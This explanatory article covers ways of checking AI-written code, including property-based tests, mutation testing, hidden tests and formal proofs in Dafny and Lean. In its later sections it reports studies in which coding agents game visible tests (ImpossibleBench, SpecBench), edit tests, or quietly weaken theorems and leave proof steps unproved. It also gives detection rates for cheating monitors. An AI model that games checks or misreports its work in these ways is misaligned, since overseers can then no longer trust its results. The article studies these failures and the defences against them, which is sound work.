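The two simplest methods did best. Anthropic attributes this kind of success to how well models infer what code is meant to do, which lets them form and test hypotheses. The symbolic execution trial fits that explanation, since the model found 13 bugs just by reading the code and the engine confirmed only two.

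Knowing the rule mattered about as much as the choice of method. It raised the score for code review from 11 to 20 and for informal proofs from 8 to 21. A person who can state what the code must guarantee can therefore still improve the results a lot, although newer models need less help. Pogorelec reports that in blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The bugs were already public, so some models' training data could have included them. That would not explain how the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and part of Linux.

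A review of this kind examines one version of the code, while a property-based test stays in the project and runs again after every change. This matters more when agents are constantly changing the code.

### Testing code that a model has just written

A language model can derive properties for a mature library from its documentation, callers and years of use, but when an agent writes a new function, the request may be the only source.

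In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 write programs for two standard collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP+. Models also wrote property-based tests for these programs. Of the programs that passed the ordinary unit tests, between 2.8% and 15.3% failed a property-based test, depending on the model and the collection. Of the MBPP+ programs that also passed that collection's private tests, 3.6% to 7.4% failed a property-based test.

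These are not quite defect rates, because a correct program can fail a test of a wrong property. But the researchers checked the failures by hand and found that 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions.

Earlier models did worse. In *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), 18% to 23% of the solutions written by StarCoder and CodeLlama failed their properties outright, and another 30% to 32% satisfied them only in part. The properties also omitted 9% to 13% of the constraints.

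A failed property can also help the model repair its code. Maaz and colleagues describe a 2025 system by He, Chen and others in which one model writes the code and another writes property-based tests from the problem description. When a test fails, the first model gets the failure and tries again. The system produced better code than the same kind of loop with example tests. For the faulty `split_bill`, the feedback would be that two people splitting one cent pay nothing in total, which makes the lost remainder easy to find. A wrong property is more harmful in a loop like this than in a bug report, because the model may change correct code to satisfy it.

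Amazon's coding tool Kiro starts with a requirements document that the user revises with the agent before any code exists. According to Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?*, the tool then translates the requirements into properties and tests the code against them. The company argues that unit tests generated along with the code pose a chicken-and-egg problem. It also says it believes property-based testing finds bugs more effectively, but this is a vendor's opinion of its own product.

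Simply telling an agent to use property-based testing may achieve little. For *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, the programmer Dan Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a decoder for the Zstd compression format under 26 different instructions, with 80 runs of each at two effort levels. He checked the results against hidden tests. No technique stood out, and runs with no instruction about testing did better than average. Agents told to use property-based testing mostly generated random inputs that the program rejected as invalid, or checked something trivial.

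GPT-6 Astra did better in Luu's follow-up, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*. It solved the Zstd task more than 99% of the time, so Luu switched to the much harder task of rewriting the document converter Pandoc. The agent now wrote useful tests with several property-testing libraries, but simply telling it to use property-based testing still did not produce them. Many techniques also beat the default, though Luu warns that, with only 25 runs of each, the default may have done worse by chance.

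### When the coder and the tester make the same mistake

A test derived from the request can catch code that doesn't do what the model intended. It won't catch a misunderstanding that the code and the test share. Suppose that a model takes "split the bill evenly" to mean that everyone must pay exactly the same. It writes the faulty `split_bill`, and then writes these assertions to test it:

```python
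assert len(set(shares)) == 1
assert total - n < sum(shares) <= total
```

The first assertion requires all the shares to be equal. The second allows the total to fall short by less than one cent per person. Both hold for every valid bill, so Hypothesis could try a million inputs without finding a counterexample, and the restaurant would still be a cent short. Planting faults in the code to see whether the assertions catch them would not reveal the problem either, because the assertions describe this wrong behaviour quite precisely.

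Let *q* be the probability that the coder misreads a request, and *r* the probability that the tester then misreads it in the same way. The probability that a request is misread and the tests miss the mistake is *q* × *r*, however many inputs they run. If *q* is 5% and the two make their mistakes independently, *r* is at most 5%, so this happens to at most one request in 400. If *r* is 80%, because the same model does both jobs or because the request is misleading, it happens to one in 25.

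In a 2026 talk on checking model-written code with properties, a speaker from the testing company Antithesis compared language models to disks. As JUXT recounts it, the speaker said that engineers already build dependable storage out of disks that fail, and could treat language models the same way. The analogy has a weakness. Redundant disks work because they seldom lose the same data at the same time, but two copies of a model reading the same ambiguous sentence are much more likely to make the same mistake.

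Using a different model as the tester might reduce *r*, but there is little evidence on how much. Holloway and colleagues had the models take turns writing the tests, and concluded that bias in models testing their own programs did not explain the failure rates. The models may still share mistakes, which would go unnoticed whichever model wrote the tests. Benchmark problems are also short and fairly explicit, so they leave less to misread than a typical customer request.

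The `LookupDict` false alarm shows how easily the same misreading in both code and test could go unnoticed. The agent misunderstood what the class was for, and the mistake was exposed only because someone else had written the code for a different purpose. If the same model had written the class from its name alone, the class would probably have behaved like a dictionary and the test would have passed.

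Someone who knows what the software is for has a better chance of catching the mistake, and a property is much shorter to read than the code. The assertion that all shares are equal takes one line, and a reader who tries it on a bill of 1,000 cents split among three people will see that equal shares in whole cents can't add up to the bill.

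## Checking that the checks are strong and independent

A property that a person has read and approved can still be too weak to catch many bugs. If the coding agent can see the tests, it can work towards passing them instead of doing the task.

### What coverage misses

The most common measure of a test suite is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't find a fault in a line that never runs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests would find faults. The body of the faulty `split_bill` is a single line, so the test that splits 900 cents among 3 people covers all of it, yet it doesn't reveal that the function can lose a cent. A test that called the function and ignored the result would have the same coverage.

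Luu found a similar weakness in the tests that agents wrote for their Zstd decoders. One feature of the format uses four streams of data, and agents tested it with four identical streams. The test ran the code but would have passed even if the program had mixed up the streams.

Coverage also can't reveal tests that pass because a model copied the expected value from broken code. *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken* (Zilberfeld, 2026) describes this problem.

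### Mutation testing step by step

Mutation testing plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests notice:

1. The developer runs the tests on the original code, and they must all pass.
2. A tool makes a copy of the program with one small change, such as `<` to `<=`. This copy is called a mutant.
3. The tool runs the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. If they all pass, it has survived.
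4. The tool repeats this with other changes and lists the survivors.

Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so no test could catch them. These are equivalent mutants, and the score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants planted − equivalent mutants)

CS SYD's *Announcing Mutation Testing in Haskell* (2026) gives the example of a game in which a wizard can cast a fireball at level 5 or above with at least 10 mana. The tests cover a strong wizard with plenty of mana, a strong wizard with none, and a weak wizard. All three still pass when "at least 10" in the code is changed to "more than 10". To catch that change, the developer has to add a test for a strong wizard with exactly 10 mana.

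For `split_bill`, start with a correct version:

```python
def split_bill(total, n):
    share, r = divmod(total, n)
    return [share + 1 if i < r else share for i in range(n)]
```

Here `divmod` returns the rounded-down share and the remainder `r`, and the first `r` people each pay one cent more. The table shows whether each of five mutants passes the three properties from earlier: the right number of shares, the right sum, and no two shares more than a cent apart.

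| Change | 1,000 cents among 3 people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `i < r` becomes `i <= r` | 334, 334, 333 | Caught, because the sum is 1,001 |
| `share + 1` becomes `share + 2` | 335, 333, 333 | Caught, because the sum is 1,001 |
| `range(n)` becomes `range(n - 1)` | 334, 333 | Caught, because a share is missing |
| `i < r` becomes `i >= n - r` | 333, 333, 334 | Survives |
| `i < r` becomes `i <= r - 1` | 334, 333, 333 | Equivalent, because `i` and `r` are whole numbers |

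The tests catch three of the four mutants that change the program's behavior, a score of 75%. The surviving mutant charges the extra cents to the last `r` people instead of the first. No input would catch it, because the properties don't specify who pays those cents. If the restaurant wants the people at the top of the list to pay, the developer can add the assertion `shares == sorted(shares, reverse=True)`, which catches this mutant. If nobody minds who pays, the mutant is harmless, but the tool can't determine whether that is the case.

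Wrong code can also get a good score, because mutation testing takes the existing code as its reference. The faulty `split_bill` from earlier has a single test, which splits 900 cents among 3 people. If `//` becomes `/`, everyone pays 300.0 cents, which Python treats as equal to 300, so the mutant survives. A test needs a bill that doesn't divide evenly to catch it. A developer who works out by hand how to split 1,000 cents will find the bug. A model that copies the function's output into the test will also catch the mutant, but it makes the wrong answer part of the test suite.

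The main drawback of mutation testing is the computing time, since each mutant needs its own test run. If the tests take a minute, 1,000 mutants take almost 17 hours on one machine. Running only the tests that reach the changed line saves much of that time. Equivalent mutants also take up people's time, because no program can recognise all of them and someone may have to study the surviving mutants.

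### An experiment with unread code

In March 2026, the programmer Peter Lavigne tried combining property-based tests, mutation testing and other constraints to see what it would take to use AI-written code in production without reviewing it. In the opening of a post on the experiment, which appears in Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026), Lavigne distinguishes reviewing code (reading it line by line) from verifying it (confirming by any method that it is correct). The experiment persuaded Lavigne that code must always be verified but need not always be reviewed.

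*Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a solution to FizzBuzz and checked it repeatedly against fixed constraints. FizzBuzz is a beginner's exercise that replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". One property-based test drew random multiples of 15 and required the answer "FizzBuzz" for each. Another constraint ruled out side effects, such as writing a file.

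Mutation testing was also useful here because it can reveal code that nobody asked for. A summary of the post gives the example of a function that doubles a number and also prints a debugging message. Changing the message doesn't make any test fail, so the mutant survives and reveals the unwanted line. The developer can then delete the line or write a test for it.

Lavigne concluded that the effort of setting up the constraints "currently outweighs the cost of just reading the code", although better agents and tools could reduce it. FizzBuzz is also about as easy a case as possible, since one sentence specifies it completely and it keeps no data between calls. In the Hacker News discussion of the post, one programmer asked who writes the tests, and another asked whether a person still has to review them.

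Lavigne was beginning to think that readability and maintainability no longer mattered and that developers could treat AI-written code like a compiler's output. One commenter disagreed, saying that agents often write working code that they can't keep developing for long. The constraints in the FizzBuzz experiment would not detect that problem.

### Using language models to plant faults

A rule-based tool that swaps operators produces many mutants, but few resemble the faults a company worries about most. Meta tried using a language model to plant more relevant ones. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, ACH, which Meta used to protect its apps against privacy faults.

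ACH gives the model a class (a unit of code), its existing tests and an earlier privacy bug, and prompts it to add a similar bug. ACH keeps the altered class, called a mutant, only if the code still builds and the existing tests still pass, so those tests miss every mutant it keeps. The model then judges whether the mutant behaves the same as the original. If not, the model writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

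In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes from seven platforms. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, classified 4,660 of them as real changes, and wrote 571 new tests. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered 36% possibly or definitely relevant, and they often accepted the others because they covered an awkward case. Acceptance by team ranged from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger.

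Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so Meta would have discarded almost half of them if it had judged them by coverage alone. An earlier Meta tool designed to increase coverage wrote tests for 32% of classes, compared with 5.3% for ACH, but caught only 2.4% of the planted faults, compared with 15% for ACH. The comparison of faults caught is biased towards ACH, which wrote its tests to catch those faults.

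The model often failed to plant a real fault. A quarter of the 9,095 mutants were identical to the original code, and in others the model had only added a comment describing a bug that wasn't there. The researchers checked a sample of 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent, compared with a typical 10% to 15% for rule-based tools. The model recognised only 47% of the equivalent ones. Once the researchers removed the added comments and discarded identical copies automatically, the combined system recognised 96%. The remaining equivalent mutants wasted computing time but not engineers' time, because engineers saw only tests that had already caught a mutant.

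ACH's tests have to pass on the current code, so they can catch future mistakes but not a privacy bug that is already there.

Later systems give the model more feedback. The system in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) gives the model mutation testing results so it can improve its tests over several rounds. It reached mutation scores of 89.5% and 89.1% on two collections of Java programming problems, outperforming both an established test generator and a model without this feedback.

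Planted bugs can also test properties of much larger systems. In Antithesis' *Why we taught agents to break distributed safety properties* (2026), an agent wrote tests for 13 properties of rqlite, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. An agent then planted up to five bugs per property. The tests caught at least one planted bug for 11 of the properties. They caught none for the other two: that a read returns the latest completed write, and that a confirmed write survives a crash of every machine, though the crash property had only one attempt.

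Antithesis separates planted bugs that never ran, which call for better inputs, from those that ran without any test detecting them, which call for a stronger check. The company sells testing software, so it has an interest in the results, but its tests also found three previously unknown bugs in rqlite, and the database's creator fixed them.

### When agents work towards the tests

Mutation testing assumes that the code's author isn't trying to get around the tests, but language models sometimes try to. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often they do this by changing the tests in two standard collections of coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. Agents were told to follow the instructions if the two conflicted, so an honest agent would fail every task, and any pass counts as cheating.

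On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected value was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it cheated in only 2.9% of cases. These rates overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. They show what 2025 models tended to do when no honest solution could pass the tests. Someone can also create that situation by accident by writing a wrong test.

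Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used possible tasks instead. Agents built 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, with a written specification and a set of visible tests. Each visible test covered one feature, while the held-out tests, which the agents never saw, combined several. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test would do both in one query. The measure was the gap

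Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Larger programs had larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

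Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued the test score instead of the real goal. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show this. An agent could write the faulty `split_bill` in good faith, pass the visible test with 900 cents and fail a hidden one with 1,000.

The two studies' results also differ for stronger models, which generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* but had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*. This may be because the *SpecBench* gap includes honest mistakes, which weaker models make more often. Whatever its cause, the gap matters when deciding whether to accept a program, because it shows how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

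### Keeping the checks independent

The simplest defence is to make the tests read-only. Zhong and colleagues found that this stopped agents from benefiting from edits to the tests and kept their performance on ordinary tasks high. However, an agent can still read the tests and write code that works only for those tests.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero. The agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. A compromise is to show the agents some tests and hide others. StrongDM, for example, hides some of its test scenarios from its coding agents.

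Held-out tests take work to write, since they must differ from the visible ones without adding requirements. If the request doesn't specify who pays the odd cent, a held-out test that requires the first person to pay it will reject correct code. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues tested only combinations that the specification already called for, and checked that a reference program passed both the visible and held-out tests.

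Having different authors write the code and the tests addresses the problem that Zilberfeld describes. A tester who works from the request and never sees the code can't copy a wrong answer from it. This requires a second reading of the request, a more precise agreement on what each function takes and returns, and someone to decide whether the coder or the tester is right when a test fails. The tester can be a different model, but it may still misread an ambiguous request the same way the coder did.

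Another model can also check the record of an agent's work for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, such monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger projects, where visible tests are also less reliable.

Letting agents stop and ask for a person can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory project tests fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A person also has to answer these requests, and agents sometimes stop on tasks they could have solved.

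### How feedback gives held-out tests away

A held-out test is most informative the first time it runs. If the agent learns the result and tries again, its next version depends partly on that test. After enough rounds, the agent may have fitted its code to the held-out tests without ever reading them.

With enough submissions, a faulty program can pass the held-out tests by luck alone. If each faulty version has an independent 1% chance of passing them all, the chance that at least one passes is 18% after 20 submissions and 63% after 100. An agent that learns from each result could need fewer submissions.

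More detailed feedback also reveals more about the tests. A single pass-or-fail verdict for the whole set gives the agent at most one bit per submission, while separate verdicts on 100 tests can give it up to 100 bits. An error message showing that 1,000 cents among 3 people should be split into 334, 333 and 333 reveals both the test's input and its expected output.

Feedback can help agents do honest work as well as cheat. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments with visible tests, allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

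A team can keep this benefit by using one set of tests for feedback and saving another for a final check before release. Zhao and colleagues never returned held-out results to the agents, so such leakage did not contribute to the gaps they found. If the software fails the final check and the agent sees the details, the team needs new tests to judge the repaired version. A property-based test can generate new inputs with almost no extra work, but if the agent has found a weakness in the property itself, someone has to write a better property.

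## How a formal specification is proved against code

A property-based test always leaves some inputs untried. A proof can cover every input at once because it works with symbols in place of numbers. For example, multiplying out the brackets shows that (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² for every *a* and *b*, without trying any values. Proofs about programs work in much the same way, although loops make them harder.

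### A specification for the bill

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, a program that checks a proof that code meets its specification. In Dafny, a correct `split_bill` might look like this:

```dafny
method split_bill(total: int, n: int) returns (shares: seq<int>)
  requires total >= 0 && n >= 1
  ensures |shares| == n
  ensures Sum(shares) == total
  ensures forall j, k :: 0 <= j < n && 0 <= k < n
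                         ==> shares[j] - shares[k] <= 1
{
  var q, r := total / n, total % n;
  var i := 0;
  shares := [];
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n && |shares| == i
    invariant Sum(shares) == i * q + Min(i, r)
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> q <= shares[k] <= q + 1
  {
    shares := shares + [if i < r then q + 1 else q];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which limits the inputs the method has to handle. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions, which must be true whenever the method returns. They state the same three properties as the Hypothesis test. `Sum` and `Min` are short helper functions defined elsewhere in the file.

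The code splits the bill the same way as the correct Python version, but with an explicit loop. People are numbered from 0, and person `i` pays the quotient `q`, plus one cent if `i` is less than the remainder `r`.

### The proof

The loop is the hard part. A verifier can't follow it one pass at a time, because it runs `n` times and `n` could be any positive number. As Dafny's tutorial explains, the author has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and again after every pass. The important one here is that the first *i* shares add up to

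*i* × *q* + min(*i*, *r*)

In other words, each person so far has paid *q* cents, plus one more cent if they are among the first *r*. When three people split 1,000 cents, *q* is 333 and *r* is 1, so the running total goes from 0 to 334, then 667, then 1,000.

The proof relies on two facts about division: *total* = *n* × *q* + *r*, and *r* is at least 0 but less than *n*.

At the start, *i* is 0 and nobody has a share yet, so the sum is 0. The formula gives 0 × *q* + min(0, *r*), which is also 0.

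Now suppose that the invariant holds for some *i* below *n*, and the loop makes one more pass. If *i* is below *r*, the next person pays *q* + 1. In that case min(*i*, *r*) is *i* and min(*i* + 1, *r*) is *i* + 1, so the new sum is

*i* × *q* + *i* + *q* + 1 = (*i* + 1) × *q* + (*i* + 1)

This is the invariant with *i* + 1 in place of *i*. If *i* is not below *r*, the next person pays *q* and both minimums are *r*, so the new sum is

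*i* × *q* + *r* + *q* = (*i* + 1) × *q* + *r*

which is again the invariant for *i* + 1.

The loop stops when *i* is no longer below *n*. Since *i* never goes above *n*, it must then equal *n*. The remainder *r* is less than *n*, so min(*n*, *r*) is *r*, and the shares add up to *n* × *q* + *r*, which is the whole bill.

No step depends on a particular bill, so the result holds for every total and every group, including the group of 21 that the Hypothesis test never generated. The same reasoning shows why the agent's version, which charges everyone *q*, is wrong. Its running total is *i* × *q*, so it finishes at *n* × *q*, which is *r* cents short. The proof would succeed only if *r* were always 0, and the precondition doesn't guarantee that.

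Finding a suitable invariant takes some skill, because one can be true and still be useless. "*i* is at least 0" holds throughout the loop but has nothing to do with money. Leaving out the condition *i* ≤ *n* causes a subtler problem, because it is then only known that *i* is at least *n* when the loop ends, not that they are equal. The stricter condition *i* < *n* doesn't work either, because the last pass raises *i* to *n*.

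Dafny must also prove that the loop ends. If the loop's body were empty, the invariants would stay true but the method would never return. To rule this out, Dafny has to prove that some quantity gets smaller on every pass and can't fall below zero. Here that quantity is *n* − *i*, the number of people who still need a share, and Dafny can usually work this out without help.

### From code to proof obligations

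A verifier breaks this reasoning into proof obligations, separate statements that must all be true for the program to meet its specification. These are the main ones for the sum in `split_bill`:

| Obligation | What the verifier may assume | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| The division is legal | The precondition | *n* is not 0 |
| The invariant holds at the start | The precondition and *i* = 0 | An empty list adds up to 0 × *q* + min(0, *r*) |
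| Each pass preserves the invariant | The invariant for *i*, and *i* < *n* | The invariant for *i* + 1 |
| The postcondition holds at the end | The invariant, and *i* ≥ *n* | The shares add up to *total* |
| The loop ends | The invariant, and *i* < *n* | *n* − *i* gets smaller and stays at 0 or above |

Wherever code calls `split_bill`, Dafny must also prove that the bill is not negative and the group has at least one person. When Dafny checks the calling code, it relies only on the method's postconditions and ignores its body, which lets it verify a large program one piece at a time. The code above gives the extra cents to the first `r` people, but Dafny cannot prove this when checking a caller because no postcondition mentions it.

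Dafny passes its obligations to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that satisfy every condition in a list. To prove a statement, Dafny has Z3 search for values that would make it false. For the third obligation in the table, Z3 searches for numbers that satisfy the invariant for *i* but break it for *i* + 1. If Z3 establishes that no such numbers exist, the obligation holds for every input.

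*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces one of these queries from Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The code being verified is a short function that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers. Its loop invariant is that the current bound is at least as large as every number checked so far. This leads to three queries, one each for the start of the loop, a pass through it and the end. A simplified version of the second query takes fewer than 30 lines, but the real one is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds general facts about lists and other standard parts of the language.

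### When a solver finds no proof

With a solver-based verifier such as Dafny or Verus, the author writes the code, the specification, the invariants and some hints, and the solver searches for the rest of the proof. *Tunable Automation* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division uses Verus to verify production code.

The search can fail even when the program is correct, because no algorithm can settle every obligation. Dafny's documentation warns that solvers often fail to settle obligations that involve multiplying two variables, division or remainders, and `split_bill` uses all three. The author can help by adding a line such as `assert total == n * q + r`, which Dafny proves first and then uses in later steps. Verus' *SMT solving and automation* explains that it is impractical for the solver to check every pair of lists in a program for equality, so the author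 sometimes also has to state that two lists are equal. For `split_bill`, it might help to state that the new list without its last entry equals the old list.

When a proof fails, it is often unclear whether the program is wrong. Dafny's tutorial gives two main causes, which it says can be difficult to tell apart. Either the code doesn't match the specification, or Dafny isn't "clever" enough to prove that it does. A failing property-based test at least comes with an input that someone can try. A timeout is even less informative than other proof failures, since by default Dafny reports only which method or other definition ran out of time. The programmer can then have Dafny check each proof obligation separately to find the difficult one.

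Proofs can also fail after a change that should make no difference. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) demonstrates this with a function that adds two fractions. Dafny 3.13.1 could verify the function, but version 4 could not. Even in the older version, adding an unused variable to the function made the proof fail. The solver chooses among many possible steps, and irrelevant details such as names and the order of definitions can affect its choices. In an example from *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018), the verifier Boogie rejected a correct program in half of the possible orderings of its declarations. A user who wrote one of the rejected versions could spend hours looking for an error that doesn't exist.

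*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) measured how common this instability is. The study took queries from two kinds of program-analysis tool and from a solver competition, shuffled their conditions to make 60,000 equivalent versions, and ran them on two solvers. It counted a query as unstable if its running time varied by at least as much as its average, or if the solver timed out on some versions but not others. Among randomly chosen queries, at most 9% were unstable. Among queries already known to be difficult, the share was usually below 15% but reached 29% for Z3 on one set. None of the queries came from Dafny or Verus, so the rates for those tools may differ.

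The usual fix is to give the solver smaller steps. Dafny's developers first added two intermediate assertions to the fraction example, but the proof still failed in two of five runs with randomly changed names and ordering. When they moved the reasoning into three lemmas, small theorems that Dafny proves one at a time, all five runs succeeded. Breaking up proofs like this takes time and experience. *Introducing DARUM DAfny Resource Usage Measurement* (2025) describes a team that considered leaving Dafny and writing proofs by hand instead of "fighting unhelpful automation".

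These failures waste time, but they don't make the verifier accept a wrong program. A bug in the solver could, because the verifier accepts the solver's answers without checking them. Z3 has 519,367 lines of code, and researchers have found bugs in solvers of this kind. Shah and colleagues built a solver of 13,612 lines that produces a proof for every successful answer, which a separate program can check. With a limit of one minute per query, it solved 90.2% of a set of Verus queries that they had not used during development. Z3 solved 97.7% with proof production turned on.

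### Proof assistants

Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started the Lean project in 2013 to combine automatic and hand-guided proof. According to Lean's developers, Z3 had caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but its proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs. Lean is a proof assistant, like Rocq, an older system formerly named Coq.

In a proof assistant, the author builds the proof with commands called tactics. To prove that each pass of `split_bill` preserves the invariant, the author could use one tactic to split the problem into the cases *i* < *r* and *i* ≥ *r*, another to rewrite (*i* + 1) × *q* as *i* × *q* + *q*, and a third to finish the arithmetic. After each tactic, the assistant shows what remains to be proved.

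The tactics produce a complete proof in a basic logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of it. A faulty tactic can therefore make a proof fail, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid one. The kernel could have bugs of its own, so developers have written several independent kernels for Lean. If one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

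Writing a proof in Lean takes much more work than in Dafny. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* divides the work into five tasks: deciding which concepts and theorems are needed, expressing them in Lean, breaking large theorems into smaller ones, proving those, and finding out why Lean has rejected something. The tasks affect one another. In one case, a theorem turned out to be false because of a data type chosen much earlier, and fixing this meant rewriting several definitions and proofs.

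So a failed proof attempt is ambiguous here too, because the statement may be false or the author may not have found the right argument. But the author can see exactly which step is missing, whereas a solver may run out of time without showing why.

SMT-based verifiers and proof assistants are becoming more alike. Lean, a proof assistant, now has a tactic called `grind` that searches for proofs much as an SMT solver does, but Lean's kernel checks the proofs it finds. Speed has been a problem because generating proof obligations inside a proof assistant had not worked well for large programs. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built in Lean, used to take about three times as long as Dafny. After its developers moved it to a new framework, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks, according to preliminary results from June 2026.

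### Cheaper guarantees

Many programs don't need a full proof, and several cheaper methods provide part of what it offers.

Types are the most familiar kind of formal specification. If `total` has to be a whole number, a compiler can reject a call that passes text instead, without running the code. *The Specification Spectrum* describes two stronger kinds of type. A refinement type adds a condition, such as "a whole number greater than zero", which would express the precondition on `n`. A dependent type can refer to a value, as in "a list of exactly `n` whole numbers", which would express the first postcondition. The faulty `split_bill` would satisfy all of these types, because none of them constrains the sum.

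A runtime contract checks a condition while the program is in use. If the last step of the faulty function were `assert sum(shares) == total`, the program would stop at the first bill that didn't divide evenly. The check takes one line and needs no proof, but the error appears only when a customer is waiting to pay. A proof can make such checks unnecessary. For example, Dafny proves that a program never reads past the end of an array, so the program doesn't have to check this at runtime.

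Bounded checking covers every case up to some limit. A computer could run `split_bill` on all 2,000,020 combinations of a bill up to 100,000 cents and a group of up to 20 people. Larger programs have too many cases to run, so a bounded model checker describes the program's behaviour up to the limit as a formula and uses a solver to look for an error. The author doesn't need to find a loop invariant, because the loop can run only a limited number of times. But the result, like the Hypothesis test's, doesn't cover groups of more than 20.

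### What proofs cost before AI

Two projects from the 2000s showed that people could prove practical software correct, and how much work it took.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. In 2009, a team in Australia finished proving that its C code matches a formal specification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C but not 1,200 lines of assembly and boot code. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified C. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the work on new research and tools.

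Testing and student projects had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144, many of them simple slips such as typing errors. But the proof also made some changes to the code laborious. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, yet the team needed about a person-year to redo the proof because the feature broke assumptions that many other parts relied on. Small local changes took much less work. The group has since extended the proof to the compiled binary code, security properties and more types of hardware, according to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*.

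The second is CompCert, a compiler that translates most of the C language into machine instructions. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a proof in Coq that the translated program behaves as the original should. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 14% defined the compiler's algorithms and 76% were the proof of correctness.

Other researchers later spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert with a tool that generates random C programs. According to the seL4 project, the early 2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which the tool found no case of a correct program being turned into incorrect machine code, the kind of error that CompCert's proof covers.

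### Why proofs suit AI authors

A kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether an expert or a language model wrote it. Proof-carrying code, an idea older than language models, relies on this. As Leroy describes it, a program arrives with a proof that it meets some specification, and the recipient runs a checker on the proof, so they don't need to trust whoever produced the program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) applies the same argument to AI agents and concludes that users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

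This greatly reduces what a person has to read. For `split_bill`, a reviewer needs to read only the `requires` and `ensures` lines and the definition of `Sum`, not the loop, the invariants or the hints. If an agent writes a wrong invariant, Dafny will fail to prove it, and a strange but true one does no harm. An agent also can't get past the verifier with code that works only for certain inputs, as it can with example tests.

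The agent must not be able to change what it has to prove. Models sometimes weaken a theorem without mentioning it, to make the proof easier. Dafny's `assume` and Lean's `sorry` also let an author leave a step unproved, so a team has to make sure that none of these remain. And a checker can't determine whether a definition means what its author intended. In the Lean project that Galois describes, more than 60% of the code was definitions, and auditing them carefully would have been arduous.

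The strictness that makes proof assistants exhausting for people can help an agent. According to Galois, Lean's many error messages give an agent detailed feedback, which it can use to correct its proof and try again. Failed attempts use computing time but do not make the final proof less reliable. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an agent that worked this way, sometimes for hours at a time, and produced a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the paper's author several months by hand.

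## What AI-written proofs have covered

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries' programmers had not planned to prove anything about them. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), language models have removed the main obstacle to formal verification, the years of expert effort it required.

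### From fuzz tests to theorems

Few open-source libraries have a formal specification, so Anthropic and Theorem used existing tests instead. All 123 libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that takes bytes from the fuzzer and passes them to the library's functions. The fuzzer searches for inputs that crash the harness, and the corresponding theorem is that no input below a certain size can crash it.

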